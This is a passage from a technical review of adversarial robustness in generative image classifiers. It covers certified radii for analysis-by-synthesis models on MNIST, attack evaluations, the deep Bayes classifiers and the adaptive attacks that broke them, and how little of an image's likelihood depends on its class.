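- z* is the best latent point for class y, and r is the distance from x to its drawing, G_y(z*).
- d is the smallest distance from x to any image that the decoder of another class c can draw.
- ε is the L2 length of the attacker's change δ.

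After the change, the search for class y could still return z*. Its drawing is now at most r + ε away, and the true class may find something better, so

ℓ_y(x + δ) ≥ −(r + ε)² / 2σ² − KL(z*) + C

The other class has no drawing closer than d − ε, and its KL term cannot be lower than KL(0). So, as long as ε is no larger than d,

ℓ_c(x + δ) ≤ −(d − ε)² / 2σ² − KL(0) + C

The label cannot change to c while the first bound is above the second. Setting them equal gives

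(d − ε)² − (r + ε)² = 2σ² [ KL(z*) − KL(0) ]

The ε² terms cancel, which leaves

ε = ( d² − r² − 2σ² [ KL(z*) − KL(0) ] ) / 2(d + r)

If this is negative, the certified radius is zero. With several other classes, the certified radius is the smallest result among them. If the two prior terms are equal, the numerator is (d − r)(d + r) and the radius reduces to (d − r)/2.

The formula printed in the paper seems to lack a square and a factor of σ² that appear here, which is probably a misprint. The numerator is divided by a distance and the result must be a distance, so every term in the numerator has to be a squared distance. The appendix also adds the constant C a second time in the bound for the true class, although the score already includes it.

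As an invented example, suppose the closest image from the 7 decoder is 4.0 from the input, and the closest from any other decoder is a 9 at a distance of 5.6. With equal prior terms, the certified radius is (5.6 − 4.0)/2 = 0.8. At worst, a change of that size would move the input 0.8 further from the 7 and 0.8 closer to the 9, leaving both 4.8 away.

Now suppose that z* has a squared length of 8, which is typical for eight latent numbers. The difference between the prior terms is then 4. With σ² = 0.1, the radius becomes

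(31.36 − 16 − 0.8) / 19.2 = 0.76

With σ² = 1 it would be only 0.38. The prior term can never increase the radius, because KL(z*) is never lower than KL(0).

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a single change moves the image directly away from the drawn 7 and directly towards the drawn 9. That is possible only if the image lies on the straight line between the two. If the drawings were fixed and 5.0 apart, the attacker would need a change of at least (31.36 − 16)/10 = 1.54 to make them equally close, almost twice the simple bound of 0.8. The decoders can produce new drawings after the change, so 1.54 isn't a guaranteed minimum, but it shows how far the bound may be below the change an attacker needs. Schott and colleagues noted that using the same δ in both bounds might tighten the result.

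### A nearest-neighbour rule on learned manifolds

When the prior terms matter little, ABS chooses the class whose decoder can produce the image closest to the input. The images that one decoder can produce form a curved sheet with at most eight dimensions. ABS is then a nearest-neighbour classifier that measures the distance to ten learned sheets instead of to stored training images. Li and colleagues also relate the likelihood of a class to the input's distance from that class's data manifold.

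Learning the sheets improves accuracy because a decoder can generate digits that fall between those in the training set. In the first version of the paper, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified 94.3% of unaltered test images, and ABS without rounding correctly classified 99.0%.

Richardson and Weiss found this rule to be optimal and robust in their symmetric case, where every class has the same small noise around its sheets. ABS meets the equal-noise condition by design, because its derivation uses a single σ for all classes. If each class had its own σ, the simple (d − r)/2 result would no longer hold, and ABS could become vulnerable, as in Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric case. A perfect density model would have to learn such differences in noise wherever they exist, so part of the robustness of ABS comes from its deliberately simple noise model rather than from accurate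 densities.

Choosing the number of latent variables involves a compromise. With very few, the decoder for sevens cannot reproduce a particular 7 in detail, so r is large. With many, r shrinks, but the other decoders also reproduce a 7 more closely, so d shrinks. The certified radius depends on the gap between d and r. Schott and colleagues chose eight latent variables because they were aiming for 99% accuracy, not the largest radius.

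### The certified values and what they assume

On the MNIST test set, Schott and colleagues report a mean certified L2 radius of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. They compare these values with a mean of 0.48 for an earlier method, introduced by Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Binary ABS compares the rounded image with the drawings, so a bound on changes to the original pixels must also account for the fact that rounding can enlarge a change.

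Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee applies to ordinary discriminative classifiers. It divides the winning class's lead over another class by the fastest rate at which that lead could shrink anywhere in a ball around the image. The certified radius is the result or the ball's radius, whichever is smaller. The rate is difficult to bound for a neural network. Hein and Andriushchenko did so for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. The ABS derivation avoids this problem because the input never passes through the decoder, so the decoder can have any number of layers.

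All these radii are small. An L2 change of 0.690 spread evenly over an MNIST image alters each pixel by about 0.025, whereas the usual L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4. The smallest L2 changes that attacks used to fool ABS were considerably larger than the certified radius. Schott and colleagues also derived bounds for L-infinity changes. These bounds have no closed formula, so finding the radius requires a numerical search over ε.

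The certificate also assumes, unlike Hein and Andriushchenko's, that the search in latent space finds the global optimum. If the search misses the closest image that another class's model can generate, the estimate of d is too high, and so is the radius. Even with the right d, the search might fail on the altered image. The proof requires the true class to do at least as well as z*, but the classifier restarts from new random points and might get stuck at a worse local optimum.

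Schott and colleagues used random starting points to avoid local optima, which is plausible in only eight dimensions. But 8,000 points in eight dimensions are equivalent to a grid with only about three points along each dimension, so success depends on the decoders being smooth enough for the gradient steps to reach the global optimum from one of those points. The certificate's proof assumes an idealised ABS with a perfect search, so the certificate is an estimate for the program that actually runs.

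## How well analysis by synthesis resisted attack on MNIST and beyond

The certified radius gives only a lower limit on the change needed to fool ABS. To find an upper limit, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on ABS, Binary ABS and four other classifiers in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. For each image, they recorded the size of the smallest change that fooled the classifier across all attacks. They set this size to zero for images the classifier already got wrong and to infinity for images on which every attack failed.

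### The attacks

Schott and colleagues used five kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image and steps to the nearest boundary.
- The same attacks with estimated gradients. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, records how the scores change, and repeats this for all 784 pixels.
- Attacks that need only the predicted label. These were the boundary attack, random noise and a new method for L0, the Pointwise attack. It adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong.
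- Transfer attacks from a substitute network, with a search for the smallest change in that direction that works.
- Latent Descent, an attack designed for ABS.

"Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST" does not apply the ordinary gradient attacks to its two analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) models, because the search over the latent variable z prevents backpropagation. Gradients can be estimated instead, but this is slow because each estimate takes at least one classification per pixel. The random starting points of the search can also add noise to the estimate.

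The Latent Descent attack uses the images that ABS generates for each class when it classifies an input. At each step, the attacker finds the most likely wrong class and moves the input 1% of the way towards the image generated for that class. Once the label changes, a binary search reduces the change as far as possible while keeping the label wrong.

This is a sensible attack, but its direction is not the best one. If the search over z finds the exact optimum, a tiny change in z makes no difference to the score, so the attacker does not have to differentiate through the search. The gradient of a class's score with respect to the image is then simply (G_c(z*) − x)/σ². To overtake the true class y, the score of class c has to rise relative to the score of y, and the gradient of that difference is

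( G_c(z_c*) − G_y(z_y*) ) / σ²

The fastest route therefore runs parallel to the line from the true class's drawing to the other class's drawing, but Latent Descent moves the image straight toward the other drawing. In the earlier invented example, the image is 4.0 from a drawn 7 and 5.6 from a drawn 9, and the two drawings are 5.0 apart. If the drawings stay fixed, the best direction requires a change of 1.54, while Latent Descent requires 2.13.

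Against ABS, Latent Descent had a median L2 distance of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the boundary attack and 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients. Taking the best attack for each image reduced the median to 2.3. Latent Descent was also the weakest of the three against Binary ABS. At an L2 limit of 1.5, it left 97% accuracy, while the boundary attack left 91% and DeepFool with estimated gradients left only 41%.

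The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had the opposite weakness. It looked very robust to gradient attacks in L2, with a median distance of at least 4.8, but the boundary attack reduced this to 1.4. Such a gap between gradient attacks and the boundary attack is a typical sign of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5.

### Results for each distance

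The table gives the median adversarial distance and the robust accuracy at a fixed limit, with all attacks combined. The limits are 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L-infinity and 12 pixels for L0.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% | 22; 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% | 36; 82% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% | 4; 0% |
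| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5; 53% | 0.19; 22% | 10; 34% |
| CNN with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9; 3% | 0.34; 64% | 11; 38% |
| Plain CNN | 99.1% | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% | 9; 19% |

ABS is clearly the most robust model against L2 attacks. Nearest neighbour comes second, ahead of the model adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks, which supports the view that ABS is a kind of nearest-neighbour rule. Binary ABS loses this advantage because rounding pixel values gives little protection against L2 attacks.

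Plain ABS fails against L-infinity attacks. A change of 0.23 to every pixel has an L2 length of up to 6.4, nearly three times the median L2 distance at which attacks on ABS succeed. A classifier that relies on L2 distances to the images it generates has little protection against a small change to every pixel. The median certified L-infinity radius is smaller still, at 0.06.

Binary ABS resists L-infinity attacks well, but much of that robustness comes from rounding the input. Its median adversarial distance is only 0.10 higher than that of the CNN that also rounds its input, and its accuracy under attack is only 13 percentage points higher.

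The ranking of Binary ABS and adversarial training depends on the limit. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy drops from 88% at that limit to 50% at 0.34. The accuracy of Binary ABS declines more slowly because rounding still protects most pixels beyond 0.3. Schott and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. They preferred the median distance because it does not require choosing a limit.

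The L0 results show most clearly how narrow the protection from adversarial training can be. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the network of Mądry and colleagues on half the images, compared with nine for the plain CNN. Both ABS models did far better, but the evidence is weaker than for the other distances. The only L0 attacks were random specks and the Pointwise attack, which greedily restores pixels one by one without searching for a better combination.

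### When a larger distance is not better

Schott and colleagues also found that the smallest L2 changes that made the plain CNN misclassify an image were almost invisible. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the changes were visible but made little sense as digits. For the ABS models, the altered images often looked like something between the original digit and the new one.

Such images count in favour of ABS. If a 4 has turned into something people might read as a 9, a classifier that answers "9" has not made a clear mistake. But Schott and colleagues judged this by eye from sample images and did not survey other viewers.

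A model can also be too slow to change its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes that alter the digit people see while the classifier's answer stays the same. They took a test image, searched the other classes for the most similar training image after small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. A change succeeded if more than 70% of human viewers agreed on a new label. They tried 100 test images for each distance:

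| Type of change | Share of images whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

These figures weaken the case for judging Binary ABS by its median distance. Its lead over adversarial training begins just above 0.3, and by 0.4 a careful person can turn most digits into others. The median L0 distance has the same problem. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, whereas the median for Binary ABS was 36 pixels. On some images, it would be wrong to keep the original label after that many changes.

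Mathematical guarantees do not solve the problem. One network that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 87% for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier version of the study, included both ABS models. It reports that models that are more resistant to ordinary attacks generally agree with people less often on these images, and gives adversarially trained networks as its example.

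### Whether the results still stand

Schott and colleagues released their trained model so that others could attack it, but comparisons with later defences do not always include a new attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, copied its ABS results from the original paper and described them as upper bounds.

That comparison is more useful as evidence that adversarial training can cover more than one distance, though with lower accuracy than training against the attacked distance alone. Under an L-infinity PGD attack, a network trained only against L2 attacks kept 0.4% accuracy, and one trained only against L-infinity attacks kept 90.3%. Three networks trained against several distances at once kept between 51.0% and 65.2%. Binary ABS kept 77% against L-infinity attacks in the original evaluation, but the attacks were different,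 so the figures are not directly comparable.

On this evidence, plain ABS is broken in L-infinity, as the original evaluation already showed. Binary ABS still resists attack there, though rounding helps it a good deal. In L2, plain ABS resisted the attacks of 2018, while Binary ABS is weak. The average change needed to fool plain ABS could still be anywhere from the certified mean of 0.69 to the roughly 2.3 that the attacks achieved. An attack using the simple gradient above would be an obvious way to narrow that range. In L0, both models resisted attack, but they were tested mainly against a single greedy attack.

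### Noise images and human judgements

A generative classifier should withstand small changes to real digits, and it should also decline to recognise digits in meaningless images. To test the second ability, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a classifier gave one digit at least 90% confidence. The plain CNN and the network of Mądry and colleagues both reached this level on unrecognisable images, while ABS did not give confident answers to images far from real digits. The offset η in ABS's softmax does not explain this on its own, because adding the same offset to ordinary CNNs brought no improvement.

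Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned a similar idea into a comparison with people. They began with noise and changed it until two models gave confident but conflicting answers. For models A and B and digits a and b, they maximised

min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

A score of 0.75 means, for example, that model A gives at least 75% to "7" and at most 25% to "3", while model B does the reverse. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, and nobody has to decide its true label in advance. The probabilities do not have to add up to one, so a model can also give a high probability to several digits or to none.

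One study compared nine MNIST models by generating images that two models at a time classified as different digits. When both models were discriminative, people usually could not recognise a digit in the image, so both models were wrong. When one model was discriminative and the other was ABS, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the one ABS had reported.

Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, giving a probability for each digit in each image. ABS's answers had the highest average correlation with the ratings. A Gaussian kernel density estimator, a much simpler generative classifier that places a small Gaussian around every training image, came second. A network that classifies by reconstructing its input and a network trained against L2 attacks came next, and the other discriminative models did significantly worse.

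Golan and colleagues tested other explanations for the success of ABS. Giving a discriminative model a separate network for each of the ten digits, as ABS has, did not improve it. Features from a network trained on a large set of photographs did not beat ABS. ABS also still did best when the images started from real digits instead of noise.

But the ranking depends on the mix of images. Nearly nine in ten images were artificial, and on the ordinary digits ABS and the kernel estimator predicted the ratings less well than the discriminative models did. No model matched people's ratings as closely as one person's ratings matched the average of the others'. The experiment is good evidence that ABS behaves more like people on strange images, but it did not measure how small a change can fool ABS.

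A second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. Golan and colleagues left out ABS because it did not scale to these images. The kernel estimator, which had come second on digits, came last of seven models. A hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their density did best overall, but on the artificial images alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks.

### Other datasets and other generators

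Schott and colleagues tried ABS on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment. It classified only 54% of unaltered test images correctly, which is less than the best adversarially trained networks now achieve under attack. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that computation is another obstacle, because ABS needs a variational autoencoder and a separate search for every class. With the MNIST settings and 1,000 classes, classifying one input would require 8 million decoded images and 50,000 gradient steps.

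A single generator can replace one model per class if it takes the class as an input. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) used a conditional generative adversarial network, in which the generator is trained alongside a second network that is trained to tell generated images from real ones. To classify an image, the method searches, for each class, for the z that brings the generator's output closest to the image. It then chooses the class with the lowest sum of L2 distance and a penalty for unlikely values of z. Without the penalty, accuracy on unaltered MNIST images fell from 97.5% to 86.7%.

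The method is no cheaper at test time. Alirezaei and Tasdizen used ten random starts per class and 200 gradient steps from each, or 20,000 steps per image for ten classes. They tested it on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of clothing, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3:

| | Unaltered images | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Adversarial training under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
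| MNIST | 97.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.5% | 41.8% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

The method looked much stronger under FGSM transfer attacks. It kept about 96% accuracy on MNIST and 72% to 78% on Fashion-MNIST, where it beat adversarial training. However, the white-box results are more relevant, and adversarial training did better in those on both datasets, although the figures for adversarial training came from another paper.

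Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their model does not hide its gradients. The distance between the image and the generated image depends directly on the image, so it provides a usable gradient even if backpropagation through the search fails. That is correct, but it does not show that their attack was strong. ABS uses nearly the same rule and kept only 8% accuracy at the same L-infinity limit, so their model's 85.8% on MNIST is surprisingly high. PGD reduced accuracy hardly more than a single FGSM step did, and the paper does not describe averaging gradients over the random starts. A stronger attack would probably reduce these figures considerably.

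Ju and Wagner (2020) tried to extend ABS to colour images with E-ABS. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, describes two problems that any such extension has to solve. First, a generator powerful enough to produce complex images may also produce images unlike anything in its training set. The model for a wrong class can then reproduce the input too well, which removes the difference in distance that ABS relies on. Second, similarity is hard to measure, because pixel distances are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of object.

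The thesis reports success in moving from simple digits to "structured colored images". It also reports that a new similarity measure considerably improved the accuracy of generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. However, *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) notes that the robustness of generative classifiers on MNIST had not been seen on CIFAR-10.

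## Deep Bayes classifiers and the adaptive attack on them

ABS is slow because it searches for the latent variable z from scratch for every class. The "deep Bayes" classifiers, which Li and colleagues presented in 2019, keep the encoder at test time and use it to propose likely values of z, so they need only ten draws per class. The paper also gave evidence that generative classifiers resist attack better than discriminative ones. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the most robust of the deep Bayes classifiers and reduced its accuracy to below 5%.

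### Seven ways to connect image, label and latent variable

A model can generate the image x, the label y and the latent variable z in different orders, and the order determines what kind of classifier results. Li and colleagues compared seven models:

| Name | p(x, z, y) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | Generative |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | Generative |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | Generative, bottleneck |
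| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | Generative, bottleneck |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z, x) | Discriminative |
| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | Discriminative, bottleneck |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z, x) | Intermediate |

The last letter of each name is the variable that the model samples first. In a bottleneck model, the image and the label are linked only through z.

In DFX and DBX, p(x) cancels, so the plausibility of the image has no effect on the prediction. DFZ models the image but also predicts the label directly from the image. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

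GBZ did best in most of the tests. It draws z first and then uses z to generate the image and the label separately. Its p(y|z) is a small network that maps z to a label, much like the last layers of an ordinary classifier.

### Scoring a class with ten draws

To score class c, the classifier gives the image and the candidate label to the encoder, draws K = 10 values of z from the resulting distribution q, and computes

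score(c) = log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, c) / q(zₖ|x, c) ]

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's preference for some values of z over others. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For GBZ, the logarithm of each ratio in the sum has four terms:

sₖ = log p(x|zₖ) + log p(c|zₖ) + log p(zₖ) − log q(zₖ|x, c)

The first term uses squared pixel distance to measure how closely the decoded image matches the input. The second is the label network's support for class c. The last two compare z with the prior and with the encoder's distribution.

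The average is over the exponentials of the sₖ, so one draw with a high sₖ can dominate it. A draw whose sₖ is 5 higher than another's counts about 150 times as much. With only ten draws, the score can therefore change noticeably when the same image is classified again.

### Three detectors

Li and colleagues also proposed three ways to reject suspicious inputs:

- **Marginal detection** rejects an image if −log p(x) is too high, which means that the image is improbable under the whole model.
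- **Logit detection** rejects an image if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y. An image can be plausible overall and still be a poor example of the class the model assigns to it.
- **Divergence detection** compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for training images of the same class, usually by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It rejects predictions that are unusually unsure or unusually confident.

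In the experiments, each threshold rejected 5% of unaltered training images. Divergence detection works with any classifier, but the other two methods need a model of the image. Some earlier defences had trained a separate generative model as a detector. Li and colleagues argued that it is better to use the same model for classification and detection, because a separate detector may learn features that differ from the classifier's and miss the classifier's errors on the data manifold.

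### Results on MNIST

The attacker in the main tests could differentiate through the classifier but did not know about the detectors. PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01. A second attack, the momentum iterative method (MIM), is similar but carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The dropout BNN in the comparison had twice as many channels as the other models. These are the robust accuracies on the 10,000 test images, with L-infinity limits:

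| Classifier | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.3 | MIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 85.1% | 32.5% | 5.6% |
| GFZ | 86.7% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| GFY | 79.7% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| GBY | 86.7% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| DBX | 58.0% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| DFZ | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DFX | 47.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BNN | 83.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On a random sample of 1,000 images, PGD at 0.3 left GBZ with 29.7% and the other generative models with 2.3% to 7.4%.

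These accuracies are low compared with the 89.3% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieved at the same limit. The case for deep Bayes classifiers therefore depends on the comparison with discriminative models and on the detectors.

The comparison is less clear outside the PGD results at 0.3. At 0.1, the BNN did about as well as the generative models. Under MIM at 0.3, the discriminative model DBX did best, and GBZ no longer had the large lead it had under PGD.

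The detectors did well on MNIST against an attacker who ignored them. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the logit detector caught 91.5% of the PGD images that fooled GBZ, so only about 6% of all test images were both misclassified and accepted.

### Results on photographs

The fully generative models GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore used a two-class task, telling airplanes from frogs, on which the generative models were 89% to 92% accurate and the discriminative ones 95% to 97%. They attacked only the 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly, so in the results below every model's accuracy before the attack is 100%.

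The strongest result in favour of deep Bayes is for PGD at an L-infinity limit of 0.05. GBZ kept 83.9% accuracy and the other generative models kept 67% to 68%, while the BNN kept 19.7%, DBX 4.2%, and DFX and DFZ less than 1%. MIM reduced GBZ to 71.5%, but the generative models still had a large advantage.

However, at the same limit, the marginal detector caught only 5.6% to 12.8% of successful PGD attacks on the generative models, compared with the 5% of ordinary images it was set to reject. Li and colleagues attributed this poor detection to their use of squared pixel distance.

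For the ten-class task, the generative classifier models features φ(x) from VGG16, an ordinary CNN already trained on CIFAR-10, instead of the pixels x, and measures distances between those features. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, GBZ kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD at 0.01 and 24.2% at 0.05, compared with 18.8% and 0% for VGG16 alone. With features from a later layer, it kept only 0.1% at 0.05.

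This variant has about 90% accuracy on unaltered images, but it depends on a network that is easy to attack. Li and colleagues warned that an attacker might find a small pixel change that brings the features close to those of another class.

### Did the checks rule out gradient masking?

Li and colleagues tested for gradient masking with attacks that do not need the classifier's gradient. If masking had made the gradient useless, these attacks should have beaten PGD.

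One attack was SPSA, taken from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the class scores of slightly different images. On the MNIST sample at 0.3, it left the four generative models with 56% to 79% accuracy, while PGD left them with 2% to 30%. On the two-class photographs at 0.05, SPSA left them with more than 95%. The others were transfer attacks, which used PGD images made on substitute CNNs. On MNIST at 0.3, these images left GBZ with 55% accuracy when the attacker had the model's output probabilities for the training set, and 71% when the attacker had only labels from queries. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

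The checks do rule out the crudest form of masking, in which the gradient contains no useful information. They don't show that PGD was close to the best possible attack, because the alternatives had weaknesses of their own:

- SPSA compares scores that vary from run to run because of the random draws of z. The effect of a tiny change to the image can easily be lost in that variation.
- The substitutes were discriminative networks. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred fairly well between generative classifiers but poorly between generative and discriminative ones.
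- According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. GBZ was already well below that on MNIST.

Other results in the same paper suggest that PGD was weak against GBZ. PGD images made against GFZ reduced GBZ's accuracy to 28.6% on MNIST at 0.3, about the same as PGD applied directly to GBZ. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the transfer test used only images that had fooled GFZ. Still, a direct attack should do clearly better than a transfer from a similar model. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this as one of the signs of an unmasked gradient.

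The Carlini-Wagner attack has no size limit, so it should succeed on every image, yet GBZ's accuracy on MNIST never fell below 66.6%, however much weight the attack gave to misclassification over keeping changes small. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5, PGD reduced accuracy to 11.6%, about what an attacker would achieve by making every image the same grey, and MIM reduced it to 0.5%. PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by at most 0.4, so it could not use the full limit.

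### An attack on the sampling and the detectors

Li and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that treats each draw of z as a separate classifier, adds up their losses, and can include a penalty for being detected. The results below are for GBZ on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.2, with the logit detector. The last column is the share of images misclassified multiplied by the share of those that went undetected.

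| Attack | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Misclassified and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
| Accounts for the draws | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| Also avoids detection, weight 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Accounting for the random draws made the attack much stronger, which is further evidence that the classifier was less robust than it had appeared under standard PGD. Trying to evade the detector as well made it harder to fool the classifier, and Li and colleagues concluded that this attack could not do both at once.

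On the two-class photographs, however, avoiding detection barely weakened the attack. At a limit of 0.1, adding the detection penalty lowered the detection rate for GBZ from 45.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.5%. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" in the density model, an area near the model's manifold where the density it gives is misleading.

### How Tramèr and colleagues broke GBZ

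Tramèr and colleagues attacked GBZ using the original code and trained models, with L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model was the ten-class one built on VGG features. They worked from the code rather than the theory. In their simplified account, the encoder produces values of z, one decoder reconstructs the input from each value, and another predicts the label. The four terms of the score are the reconstruction error, the cross-entropy between the predicted label and the candidate class, and the densities of z under the prior and the encoder.

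They suspected from the start that the four terms were not equally important, and that an attack that fooled the classifier would need only small changes to fool the detector too.

More PGD steps and more draws of z did not improve the attack at first. A simple random attack worked better, reducing accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand random changes per image. It worked mainly because the model's scores were unstable. With only ten draws per score, the model gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time when it classified the same unaltered image repeatedly. An attacker could therefore resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. More draws per score would fix this but make classification slower.

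To find adversarial examples that would fool the model reliably, Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms between the true class and the other classes. Only the label cross-entropy differed much. The reconstruction error and the two density terms were nearly the same for every class, so they complicated the attack's objective but had little effect on the predicted label.

The new attack dropped those three terms and used standard PGD to maximise the label cross-entropy for the true class. It drew 100 values of z instead of ten to get a steadier gradient. When the original model classified the resulting images using ten draws, its accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets.

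This also casts doubt on how generative GBZ was. If the reconstruction error hardly differs between classes, the label comes mainly from the network that maps z to y, and z comes from an encoder that reads the image. That is close to how a discriminative classifier works. GFY and GBY have no label network of this kind, so the same attack would not apply to them directly, but MIM had already reduced them to 6.8% and 1.5% on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their methods would work on ABS.

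### Getting past the detector

Tramèr and colleagues chose the KL version of divergence detection, which they considered the best of the three. It detected their attack on only 20% of MNIST images and 10% of CIFAR-10 images, even though they had not tried to evade it. In the original tests, the same detector had caught 91.5% of successful PGD attacks on GBZ at the same MNIST limit.

Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and did not work. The next attack used feature matching, in which the attacker picks an unaltered image from another class and changes the attacked image so that the model's internal values for it resemble those for the chosen image. Matching the output of the label decoder fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and detector together on 99% of images.

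An even simpler version ignored the generative classifier altogether. It minimised

‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖²

where x′ is the attacked image, xₜ is the unaltered image from another class and φ gives the VGG features. This succeeded every time. The generative classifier sees only the features, so if they match those of a real frog, it has no way to tell that the image is an altered airplane. The same reasoning applies to marginal and logit detection on this model, although Tramèr and colleagues did not test them.

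On MNIST, each adversarial example fooled the classifier and detector about 90% of the time. The failures seemed to come from the model's randomness, since it also misclassified unaltered images about 10% of the time. To check, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed for the draws of z, which did not affect the model's accuracy. They then maximised the label cross-entropy and stopped as soon as an image also fooled the detector. This attack succeeded on every image.

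The attack therefore shows that neither GBZ on MNIST nor its VGG version on CIFAR-10 is robust. It did not cover the two-class photographs, where the original results were strongest, or the two likelihood-based detectors on MNIST.

### Testing models with several terms and random draws

A model that adds up several terms can resist a standard attack simply because the attack optimises terms that don't decide the label. It helps to first measure how much each term differs between classes, then target the ones that do decide it.

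Because the model draws random samples, the tester should also classify unaltered images several times to count the errors that occur without any attack. Fixing the seed can then show whether the remaining failures come from the attack or from the model's randomness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the poor record of published defences to the difficulty of security evaluation. Deep Bayes is a good example, because Li and colleagues had tried several kinds of attack and accounted for the sampling, but had not separated the terms.

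Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publication. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other, which the paper does not name, did not respond. Li and colleagues had already written in 2019 that they did not claim robustness to all possible attacks.

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020), co-written by Yingzhen Li, cites the deep Bayes results as evidence that generative classifiers are more robust, without mentioning the adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues added a second latent variable for manipulations such as shifting a digit, and adjusted part of the model on the test images. The new classifier resisted FGSM and PGD better than an ordinary network, but they acknowledged that its design did not cover gradient-based attacks aimed at a particular model.

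## How little of an image's likelihood depends on its class

Tramèr and colleagues examined the components of GBZ and found that the reconstruction error and the density terms were nearly the same for every class. Fetaya and colleagues gave a general reason to expect this with natural images. Standard training of a generative classifier maximises the likelihood of the training images, and almost none of that likelihood depends on the label.

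### What the label is worth in bits

Training a class-conditional model means maximising the average of log p(x|y) over the labelled images. If the class frequencies are known, this is the same as maximising log p(x, y), which splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first term on the right is the negative log-likelihood of the image, and the second is that of the label given the image. A model that ignores the label gives each of C equally common classes a probability of 1/C, so its label term is log C. The label term is zero for a perfect classifier. Learning to classify can therefore improve the objective by at most log C per image.

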